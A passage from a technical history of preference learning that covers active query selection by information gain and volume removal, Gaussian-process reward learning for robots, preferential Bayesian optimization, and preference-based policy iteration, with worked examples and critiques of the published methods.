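They also tested the rules on five people, who had to find a given picture among 38 rendered materials by repeatedly clicking on whichever of two images looked more like it. Over 50 trials with each rule, people needed an average of 8.56 clicks with expected improvement, 17.87 with the largest-standard-deviation rule, and 18.40 with images drawn at random but spread evenly over the possible settings. Neither the participants nor the experimenter knew which rule was choosing the images. The participants were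 matching a target they could see, though, and an artist who is still deciding what looks good may answer less consistently.

Asking few questions also leaves little data for fitting the kernel's settings. Brochu and colleagues at first fitted them to the answers, but a few dozen comparisons proved too few, so they chose the settings by rules of thumb.

### Information gain

Chu and Ghahramani had instead suggested asking the question that would most reduce the entropy of the posterior. Calculating this directly takes a lot of computation, because the learner would have to refit the model for each possible answer to every candidate question, then measure the entropy of an infinite-dimensional distribution over functions.

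Neil Houlsby, Ghahramani and two colleagues found a shortcut in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). The information that an answer gives about the utilities equals the information that the utilities give about the answer, and an answer has only two possible values. Let $p$ be the probability that the rater chooses A under one plausible set of utilities, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p$ over the posterior. The expected information gain, in bits, is then

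$$I=h(\bar p)-E[h(p)],\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The function $h$ is the entropy of a binary answer. It is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The learner can compute $I$ for any number of candidate questions from its current posterior alone.

Suppose that half of the plausible utility functions give A a 95 per cent chance of winning, and the other half give it 5 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so $h(\bar p)=1$. But $h(0.95)$ and $h(0.05)$ are both 0.29, so the answer is expected to provide 0.71 bits of information about the utility function. If every plausible function instead gave A a 50 per cent chance, the answer would be just as hard to predict but would provide no information about which function is right. Houlsby and colleagues called the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, because it picks questions on which the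 plausible functions disagree.

A rule that uses only $h(\bar p)$ cannot distinguish these cases. Houlsby and colleagues tested such a rule on an artificial classification problem with a block of noisy points at the class boundary, and it did poorly because it did not account for the noise.

To apply the method to comparisons, they worked with the utility difference $g(x,y)=u(x)-u(y)$. The preference kernel described earlier is the covariance of two such differences. When both differences are for the same pair, the kernel gives the prior variance

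$$\mathrm{Var}[u(x)-u(y)]=K(x,x)+K(y,y)-2K(x,y).$$

This is 2 for the unrelated recipes A and B, but 0.4 for A and C, whose correlation is 0.8. Comparing similar recipes can therefore teach the learner less.

Houlsby and colleagues tested the method on three preference datasets, which they built from numerical data as Chu and Ghahramani had done, and on a larger set of classification problems. In both settings, it learned faster than a method that chose questions at random. In classification, it performed best overall among the nine methods they tried, although the next-best method typically needed only one or two more examples to reach the same accuracy. The first few questions it chose were sometimes poor, so Houlsby and colleagues suggested choosing those at random.

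The choice of posterior approximation made a large difference. On a cancer-classification dataset, questions chosen with the Laplace approximation gave about 40 per cent less information than the best question, while those chosen with expectation propagation gave about 7 per cent less. This was only one dataset and did not involve preferences, but it suggests that a poor approximation can waste much of the benefit of choosing questions carefully.

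*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) applies the rule to learning how a decision-maker weighs competing objectives, and *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) evaluates it for questions about moral choices.

### Volume removal

Roboticists also wanted to choose comparisons carefully, since watching two robot movements takes longer than looking at two pictures. APRIL, a 2012 method, already selected which behaviours to show a rater. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) instead generated a new pair of trajectories for each question. In their driving simulation, the program searched for movements that the car could physically make and that would form a useful comparison.

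*Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), a Stanford ILIAD post by Erdem Bıyık and Dorsa Sadigh, models the reward of a trajectory $\xi$ as a weighted sum of its features, $R(\xi)=w^{\top}\psi(\xi)$. For a car, the features might be speed, alignment with the lane and distance from the nearest vehicle. A logit link gives the probability of each answer, and the learner keeps a probability distribution over the weights $w$.

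Each answer reduces the probability of the weights that made it unlikely. Sadigh and colleagues measured progress by the "volume" that an answer removes from the distribution, which for answer $y$ is $E[1-P(y\mid w)]$. The learner does not know which answer the rater will give, so it chooses the question that removes the most in the worse case:

$$\max_{\xi_A,\xi_B}\;\min\big\{E[1-P(A\mid w)],\;E[1-P(B\mid w)]\big\}.$$

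Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of questions needed. In the driving simulation, their method learned faster than two others, one that did not choose its questions and one that did not generate them. They then ran a user study.

But the formula gives the highest possible score to a useless question, one that shows the same trajectory twice. Each answer then has probability one half whatever the weights are, and the smaller expectation can't be higher than one half because the two always add up to 1. The method worked because its search usually stopped at a good local maximum before finding this question. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Sadigh and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain. They also pointed out that a robot that only tries to reduce its own uncertainty may ask questions that people find very hard to answer.

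Generating the questions was also slow. Bıyık and Sadigh measured average times of 79 to 189 seconds per question on five simulated tasks. Generating ten at once cut this to about 4 to 6 seconds each. Taking the ten highest-scoring questions worked relatively badly, because many were near-duplicates. Starting from a larger set of good questions and repeatedly discarding the less informative of the two most alike worked better.

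### A Gaussian-process reward for robots

A linear reward can favour fast shots or slow ones, but it cannot favour a medium speed unless someone adds a feature for it. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaced the weighted sum of features with a Gaussian process over them, $R(\xi)=u(\psi(\xi))$. It kept the probit link and Laplace approximation used in 2005 and chose questions by information gain.

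Because comparisons cannot show where zero lies on the utility scale, they fixed the reward at zero for an arbitrary reference point $r$ in feature space. This changes the squared-exponential kernel to

$$k(x,x')=e^{-\theta\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}-e^{-\theta\lVert x-r\rVert^2-\theta\lVert x'-r\rVert^2},$$

where $\theta$ is $1/(2\ell^2)$ in terms of the length scale. It is the covariance that an ordinary Gaussian process would have after somebody told it that $u(r)=0$, much as the room-temperature example fixed the utility at 18 degrees.

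Subtracting a constant from any reward function preserves its preferences, so the anchor doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Bıyık and colleagues concluded from this that the anchor introduces no assumption, but it does slightly change how probable different reward functions are. The utility difference has a prior variance of 2 between two points far from each other and from $r$, but only 1 between a distant point and $r$ itself. With few answers, the choice of anchor could therefore affect the estimates.

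#### Deriving the score

Let $\delta$ be the difference in reward between two trajectories, with posterior mean $m$ and variance $v$. If $\delta$ were known, the rater would choose the first trajectory with probability $p=\Phi(\delta/(\sqrt2\,\sigma))$. The learner does not know $\delta$, so it uses the prediction formula of 2005:

$$\bar p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+v}}\right),$$

and $h(\bar p)$ is the entropy of that prediction. This part of the score is highest when the learner cannot tell which answer to expect.

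The other part, $E[h(p)]$, is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the true rewards. It comes entirely from the rater, and subtracting it lowers the score of questions that the rater would find close to a coin toss. It has no exact formula in general, but Houlsby and colleagues had shown that a bell curve fits the entropy closely:

$$h(\Phi(z))\approx e^{-z^2/(\pi\ln 2)}.$$

The error is less than 0.003 bits. Substituting $z=\delta/(\sqrt2\,\sigma)$ gives a bell curve in $\delta$ with variance $c=\pi\sigma^2\ln 2$. Averaging this over the normal distribution of $\delta$ gives

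$$E[h(p)]\approx\sqrt{\frac{c}{c+v}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2(c+v)}\right),$$

and the expected information gain is $h(\bar p)$ minus this quantity.

#### An error in the published formula

The formula that Bıyık and colleagues printed has half this value of $c$. In effect, it assumes a noise variance of $2\sigma^2$ when predicting the answer, but only $\sigma^2$ when calculating how uncertain the rater would be. The longer journal version, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues' *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (2023), repeats it. With $\sigma=1$, the two versions give these scores in bits:

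| Question | As printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Equal means, variance 2 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Means 3 apart, variance 2 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| The same trajectory twice | 0 | 0 |
| Means 2 apart, variance 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

The score for equal means can be checked exactly. When $m=0$ and $v=2$, $\delta/\sqrt2$ has a standard normal distribution, so $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of $h(p)$ is then $1/(2\ln2)=0.721$, which leaves an information gain of 0.279 bits, well below the limit of one bit. The same numbers apply to a noisy rater's first comparison of recipes A and B.

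In the last row, the difference in reward is already known, so the answer provides no information, yet the printed formula gives a score of 0.24. The same formula gives only 0.22 to a question with equal means and a variance of 0.7, which actually provides 0.13 bits of information. The error can therefore change which question ranks first. It does not affect Bıyık and colleagues' proof that comparing a trajectory with itself scores zero, which was their main theoretical advantage over volume removal.

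After A has beaten B, expected improvement selects C as the next recipe to compare with A, but information gain, using the corrected score, selects the unrelated recipe D. Comparing A with C scores only 0.08 bits, even though the result is nearly a coin toss, with a predicted 0.52 chance that A wins. Comparing A with D scores 0.26 bits, although the result is slightly more predictable, at 0.57.

#### Simulations and mini-golf

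Bıyık and colleagues first tested the method on simulated raters in two tasks, driving a car and knocking a falling capsule into a basket. When the true reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process learned it better than a linear model that also chose its questions by information gain. The linear model learned faster at first when the true reward was linear, but the Gaussian process caught up.

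Actively chosen questions also beat random ones, though the result depended on the test trajectories. Most randomly generated trajectories were dull, such as a car edging back and forth, so Bıyık and colleagues tested on a varied selection. They noted that if the test set were too large, most of it would again be dull, and random questions could appear to work as well or better. The benefit of choosing questions carefully therefore depends partly on which behaviours the learned reward will be used to evaluate.

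They then asked ten people to teach a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot was not given the scores or the targets' locations, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 50 questions in shuffled order, with 15 from each of three methods and 5 random ones for testing. At the end, the robot played the best shot according to each learned reward, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

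| Method | Test accuracy | Rating of final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |

The differences between the full method and each of the others were statistically significant for both accuracy and ratings. They come from people's answers and ratings, so they hold whether or not the program used the misprinted formula. But the accuracy figures are based on only 50 test answers in total, so an accuracy of 0.74 means 37 correct predictions and 0.62 means 31.

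The ratings are more persuasive, and they again show that a model's accuracy over pairs is a poor guide to the quality of its best choice. The linear model and the Gaussian process trained on random questions were equally accurate, but people rated the linear model's shots much lower. A linear reward is always highest at an extreme speed and angle, so it could not be used to aim for a target in the middle. The task was chosen to expose this weakness. It was also easy for the raters because they had written down their scores before they began, which most people asked about a robot's driving style will not have done.

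#### Features, dimensions and waiting time

The Gaussian process removes the need for a linear reward, but a person still has to choose the features. The driving task used four features and the mini-golf task used two. Bıyık and colleagues thought that using a whole trajectory as input was often unrealistic because it contains too many numbers. In the 2023 version, they tried a simulated swimming robot, using simple averages of its states and actions as the ten features. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process still did worse than the linear model after 200 questions.

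The calculation was also slow. Choosing one of the 499,500 possible pairs from a set of 1,000 trajectories took about 83 seconds. Neural networks can learn from many more inputs, but Bıyık and colleagues noted that they typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. From 2017, researchers chose comparisons for neural networks by measuring disagreement among several networks, a cruder substitute for the posterior.

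### Preferential Bayesian optimization

Preferential Bayesian optimization, as in Brochu and colleagues' work, is meant to find a person's favourite option in as few comparisons as possible. The learner fits a probabilistic model to the answers so far, uses an acquisition function to choose the next pair, adds the new answer and repeats.

Bıyık and colleagues adapted their method to this aim in 2023. In each question, they compared the best trajectory according to the current model with another chosen by information gain. This reduced the time per question from 83 seconds to 0.12 seconds. They measured regret, the difference in true reward between the best trajectory and the one the learner would pick. In the driving task, the adapted version had the lowest regret early on, but the original method overtook it given enough questions, perhaps because the adapted version sometimes neglected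 a region that contained the best trajectory. In the swimming task, the adapted version stayed ahead for all 200 questions. For this test, they drew the true rewards from the Gaussian process prior, so the model's assumptions were correct.

*DT-PBO* replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree, so that users, such as doctors, can see why the system recommends an option before they follow the recommendation. The tree divides the options by simple tests, such as whether a cake contains at least 50 grams of sugar. To score a test, the method counts the comparisons in which the winner passed and the loser failed, subtracts those in which the reverse happened, and divides the absolute value of the result by the total number of comparisons. If the cake that passed the sugar test won seven comparisons and lost one, and in two more both cakes passed or both failed, the score is $(7-1)/10=0.6$.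 The method splits the options using the test with the highest score, then repeats the process within each group.

The method estimates one utility for each final group, or leaf, using the same probit likelihood and Laplace approximation as before. This also provides uncertainty estimates, which the method can use to choose the next comparison. The tree cannot rank options within a leaf because they share the same estimated utility. On eight standard test functions, the tree found good options about as efficiently as Gaussian-process methods, did particularly well on functions with many sharp peaks, and ran much faster.

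*DT-PBO* chooses the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. For the recipes, this reverses Brochu and colleagues' choice, because under the original Gaussian process the expected utility of the better recipe is 0.57 for A and C, and 0.74 for A and D. Expected improvement treats A's utility as a known number, so it doesn't account for C's resemblance to A, which makes C unlikely to be much better. D has a lower mean, but its utility is independent of A's, so it has a better chance of being much better than A.

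*Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* adapts the knowledge gradient, another rule for choosing questions, to pairwise comparisons. The learner computes how each possible answer would change its model, then asks the question expected to most increase the estimated utility of its final choice. It can therefore ask for a comparison between two mediocre options if the answer would help it find a better one elsewhere.

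## 2011 and 2012: preference-based policy iteration

The methods described so far search for one good option, such as a recipe or a golf shot. But a six-month course of chemotherapy involves a series of decisions, and the right dose in the third month depends on how the patient responded in the first two. In 2011, Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and Sang-Hyeun Park introduced an algorithm that learns such decisions from comparisons. The 2012 journal version, by Fürnkranz and colleagues, added a formal framework for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which comparisons replace numerical rewards.

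Their algorithm learns to rank the available actions in each state without estimating utilities. It uses a ranking method that three of the four researchers had helped to publish in 2008. They did not cite Chu and Ghahramani's preference model, so the mathematical similarities between the two are not evidence of influence.

### Trajectories that cannot be compared

In ordinary reinforcement learning every trajectory has a return, so any two can be ranked. Fürnkranz and colleagues assumed only a partial order. For trajectories $\sigma$ and $\tau$, $\sigma\succeq\tau$ means $\sigma$ is at least as good as $\tau$. The rater is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other, and they are incomparable if neither is.

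Suppose one treatment leaves a smaller tumour, another causes less toxicity, and a doctor declines to say which is better. If the doctor is indifferent, making either treatment slightly less toxic would be enough for the doctor to prefer it, but if the treatments are incomparable, the doctor may still decline to choose. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability, because they place every option on a single scale.

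### From trajectories to policies

The same policy can produce different trajectories because the results of actions are partly random. A policy and a starting state therefore define a probability distribution over trajectories. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares two policies by their average returns, but these can't be computed without numerical rewards.

Fürnkranz and colleagues turned to stochastic dominance, a way of comparing distributions over ranked outcomes. One policy dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to produce that outcome or a better one. To extend this to a partial order, they adopted a generalization that W. A. Massey had published in 1987. If $P$ and $P'$ are the distributions of two policies, the first policy dominates when

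$$P(\{\tau:\tau\succeq\sigma\})\;\ge\;P'(\{\tau:\tau\succeq\sigma\})\quad\text{for every trajectory }\sigma.$$

They gave an example with four outcomes. A is the worst and D the best, while B and C lie between them and are incomparable with each other.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under $P$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Probability under $P'$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of this or better under $P$ | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
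| Probability of this or better under $P'$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For B, the lower rows add the probabilities of B and D but leave out C, which is not better than B. The first policy never does worse in these rows, so it dominates.

However, the test can give badly wrong results. Suppose A is death, B is survival with a remaining tumour, C is survival with severe toxicity, and D is a full recovery, with B and C not ranked against each other. A risky treatment gives A and D a probability of 0.5 each. A cautious one gives A and D a probability of 0.1 each, and B and C 0.4 each. Both treatments have a 0.5 probability of "B or better" and of "C or better", and the risky one has a higher probability of D. The risky treatment therefore dominates, although it kills half the patients and the cautious one kills a tenth. With utilities of 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1 for A to D, which respect the order of the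 outcomes, the cautious treatment averages 0.82 and the risky one 0.5.

The test fails here because it doesn't check the chance of getting anything better than A. Massey's approach allows larger collections of outcomes, and adding the set {B, C, D} would fix this case, since the cautious treatment has a 0.9 chance of producing one of those outcomes. Fürnkranz and colleagues presented their collection only as one reasonable choice, and their algorithm never performs the dominance test.

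### From policies to actions

A partial order may leave many policies that no other policy dominates, and Fürnkranz and colleagues called all of them optimal. An action is optimal in a state if at least one optimal policy takes it. One can grade the remaining actions by setting the optimal policies aside, finding the undominated policies among the rest, calling their actions second-best, and so on.

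Nobody could carry this out for a realistic problem, because there are too many policies. Cheng and colleagues had given a more practical definition the year before. Let $t(a)$ be the random trajectory that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy π. Then

$$a_i\succ_s^{\pi}a_j\iff P\big(t(a_i)\succ t(a_j)\big)>P\big(t(a_j)\succ t(a_i)\big).$$

A simulator can estimate these probabilities by running both actions repeatedly and counting the wins.

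Counting wins can produce cycles even when the rater is consistent, whereas comparing average returns cannot. Suppose a rater has ranked nine trajectories from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). Action A leads to trajectory 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B to 1, 6 or 8, and C to 3, 5 or 7. A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five.

### The algorithm

Preference-based policy iteration modifies an algorithm that Lagoudakis and Parr published in 2003, called approximate policy iteration. Both depend on roll-outs, simulated runs that take a given action and then follow the current policy. The preference-based version works as follows:

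1. Start with a random policy and choose a set of sample states.
2. In each state, run several roll-outs for each action.
3. Compare the roll-outs for each pair of actions. If one action did significantly better, record that preference.
4. Train a label ranker on the recorded preferences. The new policy takes the top-ranked action in each state.
5. Repeat with the new policy until it stops changing or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

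The older algorithm records an example only if one action is significantly better than all the others, and then trains a classifier to predict the best action. Suppose four actions have average returns of 50, 49, 30 and 28, and the roll-outs are too noisy for a difference below 5 to be significant. The older algorithm discards the state because it cannot determine which of the top two actions is better. The new algorithm records that each of the top two beats each of the bottom two, which gives four training examples from the same roll-outs.

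A label ranker takes a description of a state and ranks a fixed set of labels, which here are the actions. Fürnkranz and colleagues trained a separate classifier for every pair of actions. With $k$ actions this requires $k(k-1)/2$ classifiers, or 6 for four actions and 136 for seventeen. In a new state, each classifier divides one vote between its two actions, and the ranker orders the actions by their total votes.

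For example, suppose the classifiers split the votes 0.3 to 0.7 between a low and a medium dose, 0.6 to 0.4 between low and high, and 0.8 to 0.2 between medium and high. The medium dose gets 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 votes, the low dose 0.9 and the high dose 0.6, so the policy selects the medium dose.

Chu and Ghahramani had also ranked labels within a context, but they gave each label a utility, which forces the predicted preferences into a consistent order. Separate classifiers can make inconsistent predictions, and the vote then determines the order. The classifiers also use a lot of memory, so Fürnkranz and colleagues advised against using them for very large sets of actions. A language model choosing its next word fragment from 50,000 candidates would need about 1.25 billion classifiers.

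### The pendulum and the mountain car

Cheng and colleagues tested the algorithm on two standard control problems. In the first, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and earns a reward of 1 for every tenth of a second the pole stays above the horizontal. They counted a policy as successful if it kept the pole up for more than 100 seconds. In the second, a car has to rock back and forth to build enough speed to leave a steep valley. The agent receives a reward of -1 per step, and a policy is successful if it gets the car out in fewer than 75 steps.

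Both problems normally have three actions: left, right and neutral. The researchers added versions with 5, 9 and 17 actions by allowing pushes of intermediate strength. They expected the older algorithm to struggle with these, because neighbouring actions have similar effects and one action is seldom clearly best. The table gives the share of sample states from which each algorithm obtained at least one training example, and the share of all possible pairwise preferences that it obtained.

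| Problem | Actions | Older algorithm: states | Older algorithm: preferences | New algorithm: states | New algorithm: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 39% | 74% | 63% |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 16% | 76% | 58% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 6% | 78% | 54% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 21% | 45% | 35% |
| Mountain car | 5 | 23% | 9% | 51% | 31% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 3% | 54% | 28% |

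Nine actions form 36 pairs. When the older algorithm finds a clear winner, which happens in 27 per cent of the states, it learns only that this action beats the other eight. It therefore obtains 8 of the 36 preferences in those states, or 6 per cent of the possible preferences across all states.

The extra preferences led to better policies. As the number of actions grew, the older algorithm succeeded less often, while the new one's best success rate stayed about the same. The new algorithm also typically needed fewer simulated steps to reach a given success rate. A third algorithm used the label ranker but trained it only on preferences involving a clear best action. Its success rate also fell as the number of actions grew, so the improvement came from the additional comparisons, not the ranker.

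Each success rate pools 750 runs, ten for each of 75 combinations of settings. The number of sample states and the maximum number of roll-outs both ranged from 10 to 200. The results therefore show that the new algorithm works over a wider range of settings, which matters when tuning takes a lot of time or computation. Because the rates are pooled, we can't tell from them how the algorithms would compare if each used its own best settings.

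The researchers also tried comparing two randomly chosen actions in each state. When five actions were available, this worked about as well as trying all five, for the same number of recorded preferences. It used more simulated steps, because roll-outs of five actions can provide ten preferences, while roll-outs of two provide one. In a simulator, the number of steps matters most. If a person had to make every comparison, the number of comparisons would matter more, and comparing two actions in each of many states would work about as well as comparing all five in fewer states.

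### Chemotherapy without the −60

Fürnkranz and colleagues returned to the cancer simulation of Zhao and colleagues, whose reward of −60 for a death they had criticized. The simulation tracks tumour size $Y$ and toxicity $X$ for six months. Each month the agent chooses a dose $D$, and the two quantities change by

$$\Delta Y=0.15\max(X,X_0)-1.2(D-0.5),$$

$$\Delta X=0.1\max(Y,Y_0)+1.2(D-0.5),$$

where $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are the starting values. A higher dose shrinks the tumour and raises toxicity, and each problem makes the other worse. A tumour that reaches zero does not return. The patient's risk of death at any moment depends on the sum of the two, through the rate $e^{-4+X+Y}$.

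In place of rewards, the researchers used a fixed rule to compare two simulated treatments of the same patient:

- If the patient survives only one of the treatments, that treatment is better.
- If the patient dies under both, the treatments are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one treatment is at least as good as the other only if its highest toxicity and its final tumour size are both no greater.

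They trained the algorithm on 1,000 simulated patients, with monthly doses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0. For every pair of doses in a state, they compared ten pairs of roll-outs and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often, using a sign test at the 0.1 level. A one-sided test at that level requires at least eight wins out of ten.

On 200 new patients, the learned policy had a significantly lower death rate than any of the four constant-dose policies or a policy that chose doses at random. Its average results for toxicity and tumour size were also better than those of any random mixture of the constant-dose policies.

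But the constant doses were weak opponents. While the tumour remains, the dose cancels out when the two equations are added together:

$$\Delta X+\Delta Y=0.15\max(X,X_0)+0.1\max(Y,Y_0).$$

Changing the dose therefore has no immediate effect on the sum that determines the risk of death. Once the tumour has gone, a low dose reduces toxicity and therefore the risk. A policy that can switch from high to low doses at that point has a large advantage.

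For a patient who starts with $X=Y=1$, three months at the highest dose remove the tumour, and three months at the lowest dose then bring toxicity down from 3.1 to 1.96. A constant dose of 0.4 leaves a tumour of size 2.66 and toxicity of 1.29, a sum of 3.95. If tumour size and toxicity change steadily within each month, the patient's chance of surviving all six months is about one in four when the dose is switched and one in ten when it is constant.

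Fürnkranz and colleagues did not compare their policy with one trained on Zhao and colleagues' numerical rewards, which would have been a more informative comparison. Their experiment shows that an agent can learn a sensible treatment policy without the −60 reward, but not whether that policy is better than one learned with it.

Removing the numerical reward still left a trade-off between deaths and small improvements in tumour size and toxicity. Suppose dose A leads to a slightly smaller tumour and slightly lower toxicity than dose B, but kills one patient in ten, while B kills nobody. In ten comparisons, A would typically win nine, so the algorithm would record A as better. The rule puts survival first within each comparison, but counting wins gives a death the same weight as a slight improvement.

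### No human rater and no reward function

No human answered any of the comparisons. In the two control problems, the preferences came from statistical tests on numerical rewards, and in the cancer simulation they came from the fixed rule. The number of comparisons would also have been impractical for people. Four doses form six pairs, so ten comparisons per pair make 60 per sampled state. Even with one state from each of the 1,000 patients, a doctor would have had to make 60,000 comparisons in every round.

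The experiments therefore tested whether an agent can learn from data in the form of preferences, but they provided no evidence about learning from people who make mistakes, change their minds or get tired.

The algorithm also produces no reward function. It learns to rank the actions available in a state, and has no score for a complete trajectory. The advantage is that it needs neither a link function nor the distances between utilities. Fürnkranz and colleagues saw the ranking as a compromise between estimating a value for every action and predicting a single best action. They thought the values were unnecessary for choosing well, while a single prediction gives no guidance about what else to try.

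The disadvantage is that the preferences go out of date, because a preference between two actions assumes that the agent will follow its current policy afterwards. For a robot that often falls over, stepping onto a narrow bridge is worse than going the long way round. Once the robot has learned to balance, the bridge may be better. The algorithm therefore discards its training examples after each round and collects new ones. By contrast, a preference between two complete crossings, one successful and one ending in the river, would stay the same however well the robot walked, so a reward function could still be fitted to it as the policy changed.

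### What the framework left open

The algorithm needs a simulator that can start from any sampled state and try every action there. It could not learn directly from real patients, for example, because a doctor cannot give the same patient two different doses in the same month and compare the results. Cheng and colleagues called the need for a simulator a strong assumption and planned to develop a version that learns from ordinary experience.

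One obstacle was that preferences have no counterpart to the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it. In the earlier example of the cleaning robot, each move has a reward of −1 and moving right from square 2 is worth 9, so moving right from square 1 is worth −1 + 9 = 8. An agent can use this relation to pass information backwards one step at a time, without running every trajectory to its end. A preference for right over left on square 2 gives it no number to pass back to square 1. Fürnkranz and colleagues identified such a counterpart as what was missing for a preference-based version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state.

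They also did not know when choosing good actions in each state produces a good policy. Suppose a commuter can drive to work and back, which is faster, or take the train both ways, which is cheaper, and regards the two as incomparable. "Always take the train" is then an optimal policy. It prescribes the train home even if the car is at the office, although someone who follows it will never be in that situation, so taking the train home is an optimal action in that state by the framework's definition. Driving in is also optimal in the morning, because "always drive" is an optimal policy. A policy that combines these two optimal actions has the commuter drive in and take the train home, leaving the car at the office overnight.

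With numerical rewards, switching to the action with the highest expected return in every state never makes an agent's policy worse. Fürnkranz and colleagues had no such guarantee for preferences, and asked what conditions on the ordering of trajectories would provide one.

### Later work on action preferences

In *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback* (2013), Christian Wirth and Fürnkranz greatly reduced the number of comparisons the approach needs. The original algorithm uses a comparison of two trajectories to judge only their first actions. Wirth and Fürnkranz also used the comparison to judge later actions, in any state that both trajectories had visited.

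Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the derivation. Suppose the trajectories share $n$ states and the agent took different actions in each. Before the comparison, either action is equally likely to be the better one. The method assumes that a trajectory's chance of winning equals the proportion of shared states in which it took the better action. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the winner took the better action in any particular shared state:

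$$\frac{n+1}{2n}.$$

With two shared states, a trajectory initially has probability 1/4 of having taken the better action in neither, 1/2 in one and 1/4 in both. Its chances of winning in these cases are 0, 1/2 and 1, so after a win the probabilities become 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Each of the winner's actions was therefore the better one with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. With one shared state this probability is 1, and with ten it is only 0.55. A comparison of long trajectories therefore gives little information about any single action, and the learner has to combine many comparisons.

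The formula treats all shared states alike, so a fatal error gets no more blame than a harmless one made in the same run. It also assumes that the agent acts optimally in the states the trajectories do not share, but the method uses the current policy there instead of an optimal one.

The new method does not need to restart from arbitrary states or try every action in each one. It also updates its policy gradually, so earlier answers keep some influence. But it can compare two trajectories' actions only where both pass through exactly the same state, so it needs a limited set of distinct states.

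By Wirth's count, the original algorithm used at least 300 preferences per round in problems with three actions, because it compared three pairs of actions in each of ten states, with ten roll-outs per comparison. On the mountain car and pole-balancing tasks, the newer methods could learn a good policy with about as many preferences as the original needed for a single round. The 2013 method needed 15 preferences per round to learn pole-balancing reliably, while a variant that assumed similar rewards at every step needed one. Asking a few questions and then updating the policy generally worked better than asking many at once.

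Wirth also measured how much information is lost when comparisons replace rewards. SARSA, a standard algorithm that receives a numerical reward at every step, needed fewer trajectories than the preference methods, by a large margin in pole balancing and a small one on the mountain car. Telling the preference learner how much better the winning trajectory was helped only slightly. The loss therefore seems to come mainly from judging a whole trajectory at once, and much less from leaving out the strength of the preference.

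These comparisons also came from numerical rewards. Wirth tuned the preference methods by trying 1,000 combinations of settings, which would be impossible if each trial needed new answers from a person.

Wirth and Fürnkranz used human judgements from chess. They converted experts' annotations into comparisons between positions, and used these to fit the evaluation function of a chess program. They compared positions only within the same game, because one annotator may call a "decisive advantage" what another calls a "moderate advantage". Wirth concluded that noise was the most serious problem in learning from human preferences, a problem the 2012 experiments could not have revealed.

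The chess work learned a utility for each position instead of a ranking of moves. Most of the field also learned utilities. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) surveyed the field's methods, and Wirth's dissertation the same year sorted 15 lines of work by what they learned. Eleven learned a utility function, and two, including one by Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014), searched for a policy directly. Only the 2012 algorithm and its 2013 successors learned preferences between actions. The eleven included Wirth's own later methods, which learned a utility function because it can score trajectories that nobody has compared.

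## 2011 to 2014: ranking whole behaviours

*Preference-Based Policy Learning*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, presented a rival to Cheng and colleagues' preference-based policy iteration at the same 2011 conference. Their system learns a utility for whole behaviours instead of ranking the actions available in each state. A robot shows a person a complete run, called a demonstration, and the person says how it compares with earlier ones.

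They wanted to train swarms of small, cheap robots. Someone who wants a swarm to explore a building may not know what each robot should do, so cannot write a reward for a single robot or show it how to behave. Simulating a large swarm takes a lot of computation, and the results are unreliable because cheap robots differ from one another. But a person can watch two attempts and say which went better.

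### The four-step loop

Preference-based policy learning repeats four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The rater ranks the demonstration against earlier ones.
3. The system fits a policy return estimate, a formula that scores behaviours, to all the rankings so far.
4. The robot tries out new policies on its own, scores them with the estimate, and chooses one to demonstrate next.

Each policy was a small neural network with 121 weights. A tiny change in one weight can make a robot turn left at a wall instead of right, so two networks with similar weights may behave very differently. Akrour and colleagues therefore described each policy by what the robot did. They grouped similar sensor and motor readings into clusters, which needed no human labels, and recorded the fraction of time, $\mu_k$, that the robot spent in each cluster $k$.

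The estimate is a weighted sum, $J(\mu)=w^{\top}\mu$. A ranking version of the support-vector machine finds the weights by minimizing

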